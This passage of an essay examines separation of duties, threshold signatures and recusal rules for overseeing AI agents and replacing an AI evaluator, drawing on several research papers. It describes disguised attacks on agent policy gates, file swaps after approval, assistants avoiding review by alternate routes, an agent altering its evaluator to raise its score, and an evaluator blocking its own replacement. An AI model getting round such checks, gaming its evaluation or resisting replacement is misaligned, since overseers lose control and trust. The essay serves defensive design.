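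The discussion also says that violations can span systems, so an organisation has to consider all its systems together. Ana might propose changes in a code repository, Ben might approve them in a ticketing tool, and Chen might install them through a cloud account. Each system could have a sensible list of roles even if one person administered two of the systems. NIST says the aim is to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", so AC-5 does not claim to stop people who agree to break the rule together.

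### Putting a gate between an agent and the computer

An AI agent with access to a command line can usually decide on an action and carry it out on its own. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides this work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, not a language model. The planner can submit a structured request that names the operation and the files, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command that an attacker may have disguised. Each approval works once and covers only the bytes that the gate examined.

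A simpler approach is to instruct the agent to ask before it does anything dangerous. Jing gave three models that instruction and tested each on 150 cases, five times per case. They permitted 78.1 percent of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7 percent of the attempts to evade the rule by disguising an action. The same model often answered the same case differently on different runs, even with its randomness setting at zero.

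The main test of the architecture used 313 cases, of which 54 were ordinary tasks and the rest were attacks or deliberate faults. Of the 117 disguised attacks that could run, 98.3 percent succeeded with no controls and 30.8 percent succeeded with the full set of roles and checks. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which restricts the files a program can change, reduced this to 7.7 percent. Several mechanisms changed together in the steps before the sandbox, so the test does not show how much of the earlier drop came from dividing the roles.

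The system was less useful because it refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1 percent. With so few tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 22 percent. The gate refused none of the tasks. The refusals happened because the sandbox allowed changes in fewer places than the gate did, so some actions passed the gate and then failed. Making the two agree more closely might prevent some of these refusals without weakening the gate.

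Jing's tests also exposed faults in the handover from approver to executor. An early version checked the description of an action but not the file, so an agent could obtain approval, swap the file and run the new one. Once the executor compared the file's bytes with the approved ones just before running it, the system blocked 90.3 percent of such attacks, up from 61.3 percent. Another version accepted the same approval twice. The file-swapping fault can also affect the replacement of E if Ben approves one version of E2 and Chen installs another.

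The log also lost records when several processes wrote to it at once, 9.66 percent with two processes and 31.32 percent with eight. A file lock stopped the losses in later tests but made each write about 4.5 times slower. If a record is lost, a history-based rule can let somebody take two steps that it should have kept apart.

These results come from one computer with one operating system. The figure of 7.7 percent also relies on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect, almost the same rate, but none of those five had succeeded in the simulation. Jing counted every request for human approval as though the agent had granted it to itself. This is a cautious assumption, but it means the experiments do not measure the value of a human approver. The experiments also exclude collusion between agents. Jing assumed that the agent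 cannot alter the gate, its rules or the log, so the experiments do not test what happens when somebody proposes a new gate.

### Authors and approvers

*ContextNest* bans authors from publishing their own documents, which is a case of history-based separation. Viewers can read documents, editors can also change them, and reviewers can also approve them. Since a reviewer can both write and approve, one person would be enough under the static definition. A second person is needed because whoever publishes a version must not be its author. The software enforces this rule in the code that changes a document's status, so a modified user interface cannot bypass it.

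As written, though, the rule compares the approver only with the person who saved the latest version. Suppose Ana writes a new policy on what E should accept, and Ben corrects a comma and saves the result as a new version under his own name. The rule would then let Ana approve a document that is almost entirely hers. A stricter rule would bar everyone who had contributed since the last approved version from approving it.

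The rule is also off by default. In the default mode, the system approves every new document on creation, and agents can use it at once. A one-line configuration change switches to the governed mode. The list of who may approve what is a file in the same store as the documents. Anyone who can edit the configuration or that file may be able to remove the need for a second person, so a developer reviewing who can approve documents should also check who can make those edits.

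One experiment in *ContextNest* used 30 questions to test whether an agent would use an outdated document. Selecting only approved, current versions gave acceptable answers 97 percent of the time, compared with 90 to 93 percent for an ordinary keyword search, and used about a third as much input text. This supports keeping track of approved versions, but the paper's experiments don't measure whether a second person catches errors. Its threat model explicitly excludes reviewers who approve false information.

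### Writers and runners

*L3M* separates the power to write a program from the power to run it. In its pattern for building software, a builder agent can edit and compile code but cannot run the finished program. A runner agent can run the program but cannot change it, and can write only to a fresh output folder. The agent above them hands the program to the runner, using its fingerprint to identify it. If a malicious web page takes control of the builder, the builder can produce a harmful program, but that program won't run unless the agent above hands it over. Compiling can itself execute code, so the build needs its own sandbox.

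Some of these divisions apply to every agent, such as the ban on granting authority to oneself. Others, such as the split between the builder and the runner, are patterns that a user may ignore. An agent can hand out only authority that it already has, so any agent that created both the builder and the runner must have held both powers. The split therefore protects against a compromised builder or runner, but not against the agent that created them. The proved limits also don't cover a human who changes a grant.

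The design also addresses a case close to E's. An agent set to improve *L3M* itself could raise its score by changing the evaluator, or by weakening the statement of a theorem that its code has to satisfy. The design therefore puts the specification and the evaluation criteria under a separate grant, which the improving agent does not hold. The paper reports no experiment on this arrangement.

The paper's experiments measure how much limiting an agent reduces the share of tasks it solves. They use 37 command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each. Agents solved 41.7 percent of the tasks with unrestricted use of a command shell and no review, and 27.0 percent when they had only tools whose effects the system could undo or had bounded in advance. The same underlying model solved 59.5 percent in Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, with all permission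 checks off. The paper attributes much of that gap to its own untuned software.

Adding a reviewer affected success less. A second model, with no tools of its own, judged each shell command before it ran, and agents solved 40.5 or 43.2 percent of the tasks, depending on how the system settled disagreements. With only 37 tasks, neither figure differs significantly from 41.7 percent. But review required about 85 percent more model calls and 50 percent more text processing per attempt. The reviewer eventually judged about 90 percent of commands safe, and 2.4 percent ended in a disagreement that a human would normally settle. The evaluation included no attacks on the system, so these results show the overhead of review but not how much harm it prevents.

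### Measuring how much power a reviewer removes

*AuthorityLens* (Chen et al., 2026) examines a working system to find how many parties each result requires. For each result, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, it identifies every group that can bring the result about but could not do so without all of its members. It calls these groups minimal sufficient coalitions. The size of the smallest one is the largest k for which the system satisfies a separation policy requiring at least k parties for that result.

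They also score each party's authority over a result as one divided by the size of the smallest such group that includes it. Ana's score for replacing E is 1/3 in the original arrangement, 1/2 after Ben delegates to Chen, and 1 once she can assign roles. The method covers every state that a system's settings permit, so it counts powers that somebody could acquire later as well as those they already have.

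The researchers examined 13 configurations of three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode) against a list of 599 results. The table gives some of their findings. The last column averages the assistant's score over all 599 results, counting zero for any it cannot help bring about.

| Configuration | Results possible | Average number of parties needed | Assistant's average score |
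|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user for approval | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini, default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini, default with a reviewing model | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini, minimal confirmation | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini, minimal confirmation with a reviewing model | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |

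Full access raises the number of possible results in Codex only from 597 to 599, but it lets the assistant achieve all of them alone. When Codex has to ask the user, the assistant can achieve 318 alone, and the other 279 need both parties. In Gemini's minimal-confirmation mode, adding a reviewing model roughly halves the assistant's score without removing any possible result. One party alone can still achieve just 11 results, which finish before the review.

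OpenCode's plan mode stops the main agent from editing files in the normal way, but the agent can still use a command shell or delegate the work. The same 537 results therefore remain possible, and none of them needs a second party. A developer could make the same mistake with E by blocking one button in the release tool and leaving another route open. The researchers also found cases in Codex and OpenCode in which an assistant could avoid a review by reaching the same result another way. The second party remained necessary only where a sandbox still limited what the assistant could reach.

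Adding agents does not necessarily separate duties. When a Codex assistant creates another assistant with the same permissions, either can act alone, so the number of parties needed for any result does not increase. Chen and colleagues call this replication. A reviewer can also have the power to act alone. In the Codex mode where a model gives approval instead of the user, the reviewing model could bring about 134 of the results by itself.

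The method counts the parties that a system requires but doesn't estimate the chance that any of them will object. If the researchers missed a route, the true number may be lower than reported. They also weight every result equally, regardless of the harm it could do. Most importantly for E, they count each reviewer as a separate party, however independent or careful it is. A reviewer that accepted everything would lower the assistant's score as much as a strict one would. The paper cites a report by Anthropic that human approvers accept most permission requests.

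## How do threshold approvals work, and how should the numbers be chosen?

A rule that requires several parties to agree must set how many are enough, and software needs a way to check that they have agreed. Suppose the developer in the example wants three of its five named approvers to agree before any important decision, and E is still one of the five. Software can check this 3-of-5 rule by counting signatures, splitting a secret or combining partial signatures. Each method can confirm that there are enough approvals, but not all of them reveal who approved, which matters if E's approval should not count.

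### Separate signatures

In the simplest arrangement, often called multisig, each approver signs the fingerprint of E2 with a private key. The release program holds the five matching public keys and installs E2 once it has verified signatures from three of the approvers. The record shows whose key made each signature, so the program can exclude any made with E's.

The weakness of threshold approval is that keys can be stolen. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) describes a design for companies that hold digital assets for others. Porechna points out that anyone who steals three of the signing keys can approve anything, and that a stolen key works until someone replaces it.

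### Splitting a secret

The developer could instead put the power to install E2 behind one secret key and divide that key among the approvers. Physical locks are impractical for this. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Even a 3-of-5 rule takes ten locks and six keys per approver, because for each pair of approvers there must be a separate lock that neither can open but any of the other three can.

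Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and in general k points fix a polynomial of degree k−1. The secret is the height of such a curve at x = 0, and each approver receives one other point on it.

Take a secret of 9 and a 3-of-5 rule. The person who sets up the scheme picks two random numbers, say 2 and 1, and forms q(x) = 9 + 2x + x². All the arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 13. The five shares are then:

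| Approver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q(x) before taking the remainder | 12 | 17 | 24 | 33 | 44 |
| Share | 12 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Approvers 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret from the formula q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). This gives 36 − 12 + 11 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 13, so the secret is 9. Any other three approvers can do the same with different multipliers. But approvers 1 and 2 know only that the secret is the remainder when 24 + q(3) is divided by 13. The missing share could be any number from 0 to 12, and each possibility gives a different secret, so all thirteen secrets remain equally likely. Two shares therefore reveal nothing about the secret, however much computing power their holders have. Real systems use a prime number far larger than 13, so that nobody can try every secret.

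Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share of the company's key. A signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The bank sees the company's signature but can't tell which executives supplied their cards. The scheme also depends on the device being trustworthy, because the whole key briefly exists inside it. A tampered-with device could keep a copy of the key or sign a different document.

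An approver can also hold more than one share. Shamir suggests giving the president three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one. With a threshold of three, the president can then sign alone. That may suit company cheques, but it would defeat a rule meant to involve several people in replacing E.

The approvers can also renew their shares by moving to a new random curve with the same secret. A thief who took two shares before the renewal and a third after it has points from two different curves, which can't be combined to recover the secret.

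### Threshold signatures

With a threshold signature, each approver uses a share of the key to compute part of a signature, and a program combines enough parts into one signature without ever assembling the key. According to *Asynchronous BFT Asset Transfer* (2024), a design for digital payments, the verifier needs only one public key for the whole group, and in efficient schemes the signature stays the same size however many people sign.

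This compactness can make it impossible to tell who signed. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) distinguishes accountable schemes, which reveal every signer, from private ones, which reveal neither the signers nor the threshold. Boneh and Komlo (2022), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, offer a compromise in which the public learns nothing about the signers, but whoever holds a separate tracing key can identify them. The security definition requires that one group of signers cannot frame another. Publishing the tracing key makes the scheme accountable, and destroying it makes the scheme private.

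With a private scheme, the release program cannot exclude E's approval because the scheme hides whether E approved. The developer would have to create a second key for decisions about E and share it among only the other four approvers.

Porechna's design keeps the signers' names visible. Each member signs with an ordinary key and also contributes a value computed from Shamir-style shares. The operation goes ahead only if enough signatures verify and the values combine correctly. Stealing three signing keys is therefore not enough, as long as their owners have not already used the same single-use shares to approve something else. Every member contributes random numbers to create the shares, so no single person deals them out, and nobody learns the totals.

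| Method | What a valid result proves | Does it show who approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | k different listed keys signed this version | Yes, by key |
| Shamir's secret sharing | Somebody brought k shares together | No, unless the device keeps a record |
| Private threshold signature | k shares took part in signing this version | No |
| Traceable threshold signature | The same | Only to the holder of the tracing key |
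| Porechna's combined design | k listed keys signed, and their owners' shares agree | Yes, by key |

Porechna notes that bribing or coercing enough members defeats her design just as it defeats the others, and calls the threshold "an assumption about member independence". In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) suggest requiring any M of N authorised people to sign the rules that constrain an AI system. Their proofs address whether the AI could forge or bypass signed rules, and they assume that the signatories chose adequate rules.

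### The two bounds on k

Let c be the largest number of approvers who might collude, counting those whose keys a single attacker might steal. If k were c or less, these approvers could install E2 by themselves, so k must be at least c + 1. Let a be the largest number who might be out of reach when a decision is due. If k were more than n − a, the remaining approvers could not reach the threshold even if they all agreed. Together these give

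c + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − a,

and a suitable k exists only if n is at least c + a + 1.

If two of five approvers might collude and two might be away, the threshold must be three. Shamir recommends the same proportions for protecting a key: n = 2k − 1, where n is the number of shares and k is the number needed to recover the key. The key can then be recovered even if k − 1 shares are destroyed, and it stays secret even if k − 1 of the remaining shares are exposed.

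Recusing E leaves four approvers. If any two of them might collude, k must still be three, and the developer can now tolerate only one absence. If E was one of the two possible colluders, only one remains, and a k of two would satisfy the bound and allow two absences.

Approvers can also collude to block a decision by refusing it. This takes n − k + 1 of them, which is three under a 3-of-5 rule but only two under a 3-of-4 rule. Under the 3-of-4 rule, two people who report to the manager responsible for E could block E's replacement even though E is recused. To guard against this, a developer has to count potential colluders as unreachable too. To withstand two colluders who might either approve or refuse, while one honest approver is on holiday, it needs at least six approvers and a threshold of three.

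### Honest mistakes

The bounds concern approvers who act together on purpose. Honest approvers can also make the same mistake by chance, and a higher threshold makes this less likely. Suppose E2 is unfit for the job, and each of the five approvers has an independent 5 percent chance of approving it anyway. The probability that exactly j of them do so is C(5, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95⁵⁻ʲ, where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from five. A 3-of-5 rule fails if three, four or five approve:

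- Three: 10 × 0.000125 × 0.9025 = 0.001128
- Four: 5 × 0.00000625 × 0.95 = 0.000030
- Five: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

The total is about 0.0012, or one failure in 860 decisions about an unfit successor.

That figure assumes that E is as likely as anyone else to spot the fault. But an evaluator with a blind spot may be certain to approve a successor that shares it. If E's vote still counts, only two of the other four have to make a mistake for the successor to be approved. The chance that none of them does is 0.95⁴ = 0.814506, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ = 0.171475. The chance that at least two do is therefore 1 − 0.814506 − 0.171475 = 0.014, about twelve times the earlier figure.

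With E recused and a threshold of three, the rule fails only if at least three of the other four approve. The probability of that is 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ = 0.000475 + 0.000006, or about 0.0005. But if the developer lowers the threshold to two because the panel is smaller, the probability returns to 0.014, the same as if E had voted yes.

Recusal makes it harder to gather a quorum. If each approver is away a tenth of the time, at least three of five are present with probability 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905 = 0.991. With E recused, at least three of the remaining four are present with probability 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.9⁴ = 0.2916 + 0.6561 = 0.948. The developer would fail to raise a quorum about once in 19 attempts, compared with once in 117 when all five can vote. Appointing a fifth approver in E's place would restore the probability of a quorum to 0.991,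 but would raise the chance of a wrong approval from 0.0005 to 0.0012.

These calculations assume that the approvers err independently, but real approvers often do not. Suppose that with probability 0.02 something misleads all of them at once, such as a shared test report that misses the fault. The 3-of-5 rule then fails with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001158 = 0.021, about 18 times the original figure.

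| Rule for replacing E | Unfit E2 passes (independent errors) | Unfit E2 passes (with common cause) | Quorum available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five, E errs like the others | 0.0012 | 0.0211 | 0.991 |
| Three of five, E always present and certain to approve | 0.0140 | 0.0337 | 0.996 |
| E recused, two of four | 0.0140 | 0.0337 | 0.996 |
| E recused, three of four | 0.0005 | 0.0205 | 0.948 |
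| E recused, four of four | 0.000006 | 0.0200 | 0.656 |

The third column never falls below 0.02, whatever the threshold. With E recused and a threshold of three, requiring a fourth approval lowers the figure only from 0.0205 to 0.0200, while the chance of a quorum drops to about two in three. Commissioning a second, separate test report could lower it far more. The 5 percent and 2 percent are illustrative, and a developer would struggle to measure its own rates, since unfit successors are rare and some pass unnoticed. But the common cause will dominate the result unless it is much rarer than individual error.

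### More approvals block good changes too

A fit successor also has to win approval. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed this trade-off for organisations that choose among projects. In their model, each of n committee members approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂, and the committee accepts a project if at least k members approve. Raising k always makes the committee less likely to accept either kind of project.

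Suppose each of five approvers would approve a fit E2 with probability 0.90 and an unfit one with probability 0.05.

| Approvals required | Unfit E2 accepted | Fit E2 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.2262 | 0.99999 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.0226 | 0.9995 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.9914 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.9185 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.5905 |

Raising the threshold from three approvals to four blocks another 0.0011 of the unfit successors and 0.0729 of the fit ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let α be the proportion of proposals that are good, z₁ the gain from accepting a good one and z₂ the loss from accepting a bad one. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into β = (1−α)z₂ / (αz₁) and show that the best threshold k maximises the chance of accepting a good project minus β times the chance of accepting a bad one. The fourth approval is therefore worthwhile only if β exceeds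 0.0729/0.001128, or about 65. If nine in ten proposed successors are fit, an unfit one would have to do more than 580 times as much harm as a fit one does good. That ratio is high, but the harm could be that large if the evaluator is meant to prevent the release of a dangerous system.

Simple majority is the best rule when β is 1 and approvers are as prone to accepting bad projects as to rejecting good ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best threshold is above a majority if β is greater than 1 and approvers are more prone to the first error, and below a majority if β is less than 1 and they are more prone to the second.

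Enlarging the panel without raising k makes it more permissive. A 3-of-7 rule would accept an unfit E2 with probability 0.0038, three times the figure for 3-of-5. A 4-of-7 rule does better than 3-of-5 on both counts, accepting an unfit successor with probability 0.0002 and a fit one with probability 0.997. In the model, only the effort of evaluation stops an organisation from adding members until it makes almost no errors. Approvers can save effort by working in sequence, each seeing only what the previous one passed. This accepts the same proposals as requiring unanimity, but with p₂ at 0.05 the second approver would examine only one unfit successor in twenty.

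The model assumes that members are equally able, make errors independently and report only yes or no. If the second approver checks less carefully because the first has already approved, or if all seven members read the same flawed report, the advantage of the larger panel shrinks or disappears.

### Panels of AI validators

Two 2026 proposals by Jun He and Deying Yu use panels of automated evaluators to decide whether an AI agent may change a company's cloud systems. Both require other conditions to be met besides a minimum number of approvals.

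In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, each evaluator approves, rejects or abstains, and the rule has three possible outcomes:

- Reject, if anyone with a veto rejects or if at least r evaluators reject.
- Approve, if neither of those things happens and at least k evaluators approve.
- Escalate in every other case, for instance to a person.

For example, with k = 4 and r = 3, a panel of seven that split into three approvals, two rejections and two abstentions would escalate the change. The prototype has seven evaluators in five classes: two check written policy, two check what depends on the affected resource, one assesses risk, one simulates the effects and one refers matters to a human. Low-risk changes need three approvals from at least two classes, and high-risk changes need four from at least three. For protected resources, the dependency checkers and the evaluator that refers matters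 to a human also have a veto.

If E held such a veto, it could block its own replacement even if its approvals were excluded. A recusal rule therefore has to cover vetoes and rejections as well as approvals.

The prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe changes in a set of 10,000 synthetic changes, while a simple policy check let through 336 of them. The unsafe changes came from five known types, such as stale information and malformed evaluator output, so the result shows that the rule worked on faults its designers had anticipated. The reported measures don't include an overall rate of safe changes wrongly refused, the other error in Sah and Stiglitz's trade-off.

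He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, go further and make the panel depend on the change. A program first scores how much harm a change could do, taking account of how many resources it affects, the privileges it requires, how hard it is to reverse, how sensitive the data are and how much is uncertain. The score determines the size of the panel, which was two, four or seven language-model validators in the tests. It also sets how strict the remaining conditions are. A change goes ahead only if all of the following hold:

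1. The panel is exactly the one that a fixed selection procedure picks from the register of validators, so nobody can shop for a lenient panel.
2. No two members have failed together too often on past cases.
3. The approvals, each weighted by the validator's authority and estimated reliability, add up to a required total.
4. No validator in a critical role, such as security auditor, rejects the change with high confidence.
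5. Every signature is valid.
6. Every vote refers to the same change, the same evidence and the current state of the system.

If the procedure cannot assemble a suitable panel, the system rejects the change or escalates it.

He and Yu tested this on 500 invented scenarios, based on templates and known kinds of incident. They used 100 for calibration. The main results come from 250 safe and 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times, and exclude the remaining 30, which were ambiguous.

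| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of copies did no better at stopping unsafe changes than an agent that reviewed its own work. The copies ran on a compact model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of reviewers, but the result is consistent with copies failing together for a common reason. Removing the diversity conditions from the full system raised unsafe approvals from 0.3 to 6.9 percent. Separately, removing the veto raised them to 3.7 percent, and ignoring the validators' estimated reliability raised them to 2.1 percent.

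In a separate simulation, He and Yu resampled the validators' results to make them fail together more often. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1 percent with no correlation to 0.8 percent at a correlation of 0.5, and to 8.4 percent when failures coincided completely. The diversity condition is meant to prevent such highly correlated failures, but it relies on estimates from the calibration scenarios. Only 30 of those scenarios, spread over three technical fields, were unsafe, so there were few chances to observe two validators missing the same danger. He and Yu also acknowledge that comparing validators in pairs can miss a weakness that appears only when three or more fail together.

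The 0.3 percent figure amounts to about two wrong approvals in 600 trials, on scenarios that the system's designers wrote and labelled. They compare a median delay of 12 minutes for human review with 1.45 to 4.12 seconds for their panels, but they assumed the 12-minute figure and ran no trials with human reviewers.

Neither prototype has handled a proposal to replace one of its own evaluators. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, the selection procedure favours validators with high authority, a weight that reflects past reliability and expertise. The eligibility checks include whether a validator has a valid key and permission to read the relevant data, but not whether it has an interest in the outcome. A long-serving evaluator with a good record could therefore be among the first chosen to judge its own successor, unless somebody adds a rule to exclude it.

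## Who may replace the evaluator, and who may change the rule that says so?

The rule for replacing an evaluator E with E2 can treat E's approval as sufficient, necessary or irrelevant. If it is sufficient, E can install E2 by approving it. If it is necessary, nobody can install E2 without E's approval. If it is irrelevant, E's decision doesn't affect the outcome. Under a 3-of-5 rule with E on the panel, E can neither install nor block E2 alone, but its vote can still decide the outcome.

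If E's approval is enough to appoint its replacement, the decision is quick and rests with whoever knows the work best. Many charities work this way, with existing trustees choosing new ones. The drawback is that E can pass its blind spots on to its replacement, as it did with E2 in the logging example.

If replacing E requires E's approval, other people cannot swap it for a more lenient evaluator on their own. M's developers might tire of rejections and propose an E2 that accepts nearly everything, and E could reject the proposal. But E could also reject a better successor, either because it cannot detect the improvement or because the team behind E wants to keep its position. And if E stopped working, nobody could give the approval needed to replace it.

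When E's approval doesn't count, the other four approvers can remove E if it is faulty. Excluding E also makes an unfit successor less likely to be approved, as long as the threshold stays at three. However, the four may know much less than E about the changes it judges, and a strict E has no protection if all four want fewer rejections.

### The case for letting incumbents judge

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule (2012) calls the maxim against judging one's own cause a "misleading half-truth". He accepts that impartiality is sometimes the right aim, but argues that public law often makes officials the judges of their own powers, and sometimes should. He notes that some institutions even determine their own membership. For example, each house of the US Congress judges the elections and qualifications of its members.

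Vermeule weighs impartiality against expertise, independence and institutional "energy", or the capacity to act. All three matter for E. E has judged every change to M, and the people who run E know which of its tests are unreliable. E would have little independence if M's developers could replace it whenever it rejected a change. A panel of outsiders also takes longer to decide than an incumbent.

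Sometimes everyone who could decide has an interest in the outcome. American judges hear cases about judicial pay under a "rule of necessity", since every judge who could hear them is paid from the same source. Even in *Dimes*, the judges who advised the House of Lords accepted that Lord Cottenham could sign the order allowing the appeal to go ahead, because nobody else had the power to.

The usual reply is that an incumbent can give evidence without voting. The four approvers can read E's test results and the written objections of the team that runs it, so they can still use E's expertise when E is recused. This doesn't fully answer the argument from independence, because the four are free to ignore what they read. But giving E a veto would protect a bad evaluator as well as a good one. It would be better to choose approvers who do not answer to M's developers and make them reply to those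 objections on the record.

Somebody also has to enforce recusal. *Perceptions of Justice* (Bassett and Perschbacher, 2014) observes that a challenged judge is almost always the first, and often the last, to rule on their own impartiality. If colleagues had that power instead, a majority could exclude somebody who disagrees with them. Orth (2023) concludes that a court lacks the constitutional authority to disqualify one of its sitting justices, even if that justice refers the question to it. The developer can avoid part of this problem by having the release program reject E's key automatically, but still needs to name, before any dispute, who decides whether the manager responsible for E must stand aside too.

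### Can a rule authorise its own replacement?

The four approvers get their power from a rule, and somebody can change that rule. Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, described a puzzle about such changes in *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969). He was writing about the Danish constitution's amendment clause, but the same argument applies to E.

Suppose rule R allows three of the four approvers to change the gate's rules, and allows no other way of changing them. The approvers use R to replace R with R′, under which E and one approver are enough. R′ seems valid because they followed R. But R′ permits changes that R forbids, so the conclusion that R′ is valid contradicts the premise that only R's procedure can change the rules. Ross concluded that R′ cannot derive its authority from R. He instead proposed a higher rule that the amendment procedure cannot change: obey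 the authority that R sets up until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on.

Other philosophers reply that R and R′ never conflict because they apply at different times. Peter Suber argued instead, in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), that a change to an amendment clause is valid because people accept it, and doesn't need a consistent logical derivation. His evidence was that legislatures do amend their amendment clauses and courts accept the results. Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which each move is a proposal to change the rules. Some of its starting rules are "immutable", but the players can amend one after voting unanimously to make it mutable.

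Nomic's two-step change illustrates a practical risk. Suppose that replacing E takes three approvals but changing the threshold takes only two. Two approvers can then lower the threshold to two and replace E by themselves. The protection against replacing E is therefore only as strong as the easiest route to replacing it, including routes that change the rules first. Changing the threshold should take at least three approvals, and so should changing the clause that sets this requirement. Article V of the US Constitution has a possible gap of this kind. It bars any amendment that deprives a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, but it does not expressly protect that bar from amendment.

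Approvers may also miss what a new rule would do later. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), AI agents govern a simulated shared resource by writing rules as short programs. The software runs each proposal on a copy of the current world and shows the voters what changed, including whether the rule would remove anybody from the game. If a removal depends on a condition that is false at the time, it doesn't appear on the ballot. Similarly, suppose a rule lets one manager approve E2 whenever E is offline. A developer who tests the rule only while E is online could miss that effect.

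### When two approvers must remove one

*Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which A and B govern a system and must both approve any change to its governance. A proposes to remove B, which would leave A as the only member, with an approval threshold of one. A's approval would be enough under the proposed rules, so a carelessly written program might install them without B's approval.

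The program must freeze the membership and threshold that applied before the proposal and count approvals against those. If A proposes removing B when the frozen state has members {A, B} and a threshold of two, B still counts as a member, so A's single approval fails. A team that wants an emergency procedure for removing members must set one up independently beforehand, and cannot recalculate the vote when the need arises.

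This seems to contradict recusal, under which B would not vote on B's own removal. With only two members, though, recusal would let either one remove the other and take complete control, which the frozen rule is meant to prevent. Counting B's vote prevents this but lets B veto the removal. The group can avoid both problems by adding members before anybody wants to remove one. The developer in the example has four approvers besides E, so it can recuse E and still require three approvals, provided it wrote that recusal into the rules beforehand.

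Wang and colleagues tested their design on 72 scenarios with two existing policy engines, programs that apply written rules to requests. They used invented data and no real signers. Independent reviewers rejected two earlier versions. After the final version had passed, another review found that the gate accepted a payment request that lacked a required field. The separate program the researchers had written to check the gate also accepted it, and the two had agreed on all 144 archived records.

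A valid approval can also become invalid over time. If the four approve E2 on Monday and one of them leaves on Tuesday, the approval may no longer be valid on Friday. Wang and colleagues recommend specifying what the program must check again before it acts.

The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, requires approval from the new set of signers as well as the old. Its root file lists the trusted keys and how many of them must sign. A computer accepts a new root file only if it has enough signatures to meet both the old file's threshold and its own. In the case of A and B, the old threshold still requires both of them. Signatures from the new keys show that someone can sign with them, so a mistyped key cannot leave the system with nobody able to sign the next change.

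A developer could use the same approach for E2. E2 would have to demonstrate that it works before taking over, and the existing approvers would still have to authorise it. The Update Framework also has a weakness here. Anyone who steals enough old keys can appoint new ones, and if the owners lose too many keys, only a new root file delivered by another route can restore the system.

### A committee that cannot vote on its own removal

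Cardano, a blockchain that many independent computers maintain, applies these ideas on a large scale. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) describes three voting bodies. Representatives vote with the currency that holders have delegated to them. Operators run the computers that produce new blocks. Constitutional Committee members have one vote each and judge whether proposals comply with a written constitution.

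| Change | Representatives | Operators | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the committee | 67% | 51% | No vote |
| Appoint a new committee | 67% | 51% | No vote |
| Adopt a new constitution | 67% | 51% | More than 67% |
| Upgrade the protocol | 60% | 51% | More than 67% |
| Change the governance thresholds | 67% | No vote | More than 67% |

The committee has no vote on its own removal or replacement, so that it cannot cause a deadlock. Two other bodies must agree to any such change, because representatives who could dismiss the committee on their own could install one that approved everything. After a dismissal, proposals that need the committee's approval have to wait until a new one takes office. For E, the equivalent would be to halt changes to M until a successor was in place, which would be inconvenient but safe.

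Talmon and Elem call a system self-amending if a decision can alter the conditions for later decisions. To raise their own threshold from 67 to 75 percent, Cardano's representatives would need 67 percent approval, because the old threshold applies until the change takes effect.

The last row of the table shows a gap in the committee's recusal. The governance thresholds include the percentages needed to remove the committee, and changing them requires the committee's approval, so it could block a proposal to make its own removal easier. The operators have no vote on the thresholds, even though one threshold determines how many operators must agree to a new committee. Automatic limits restrict how far the thresholds can move, but a developer that recuses E from votes on its own replacement should also recuse it from votes on the replacement rule.

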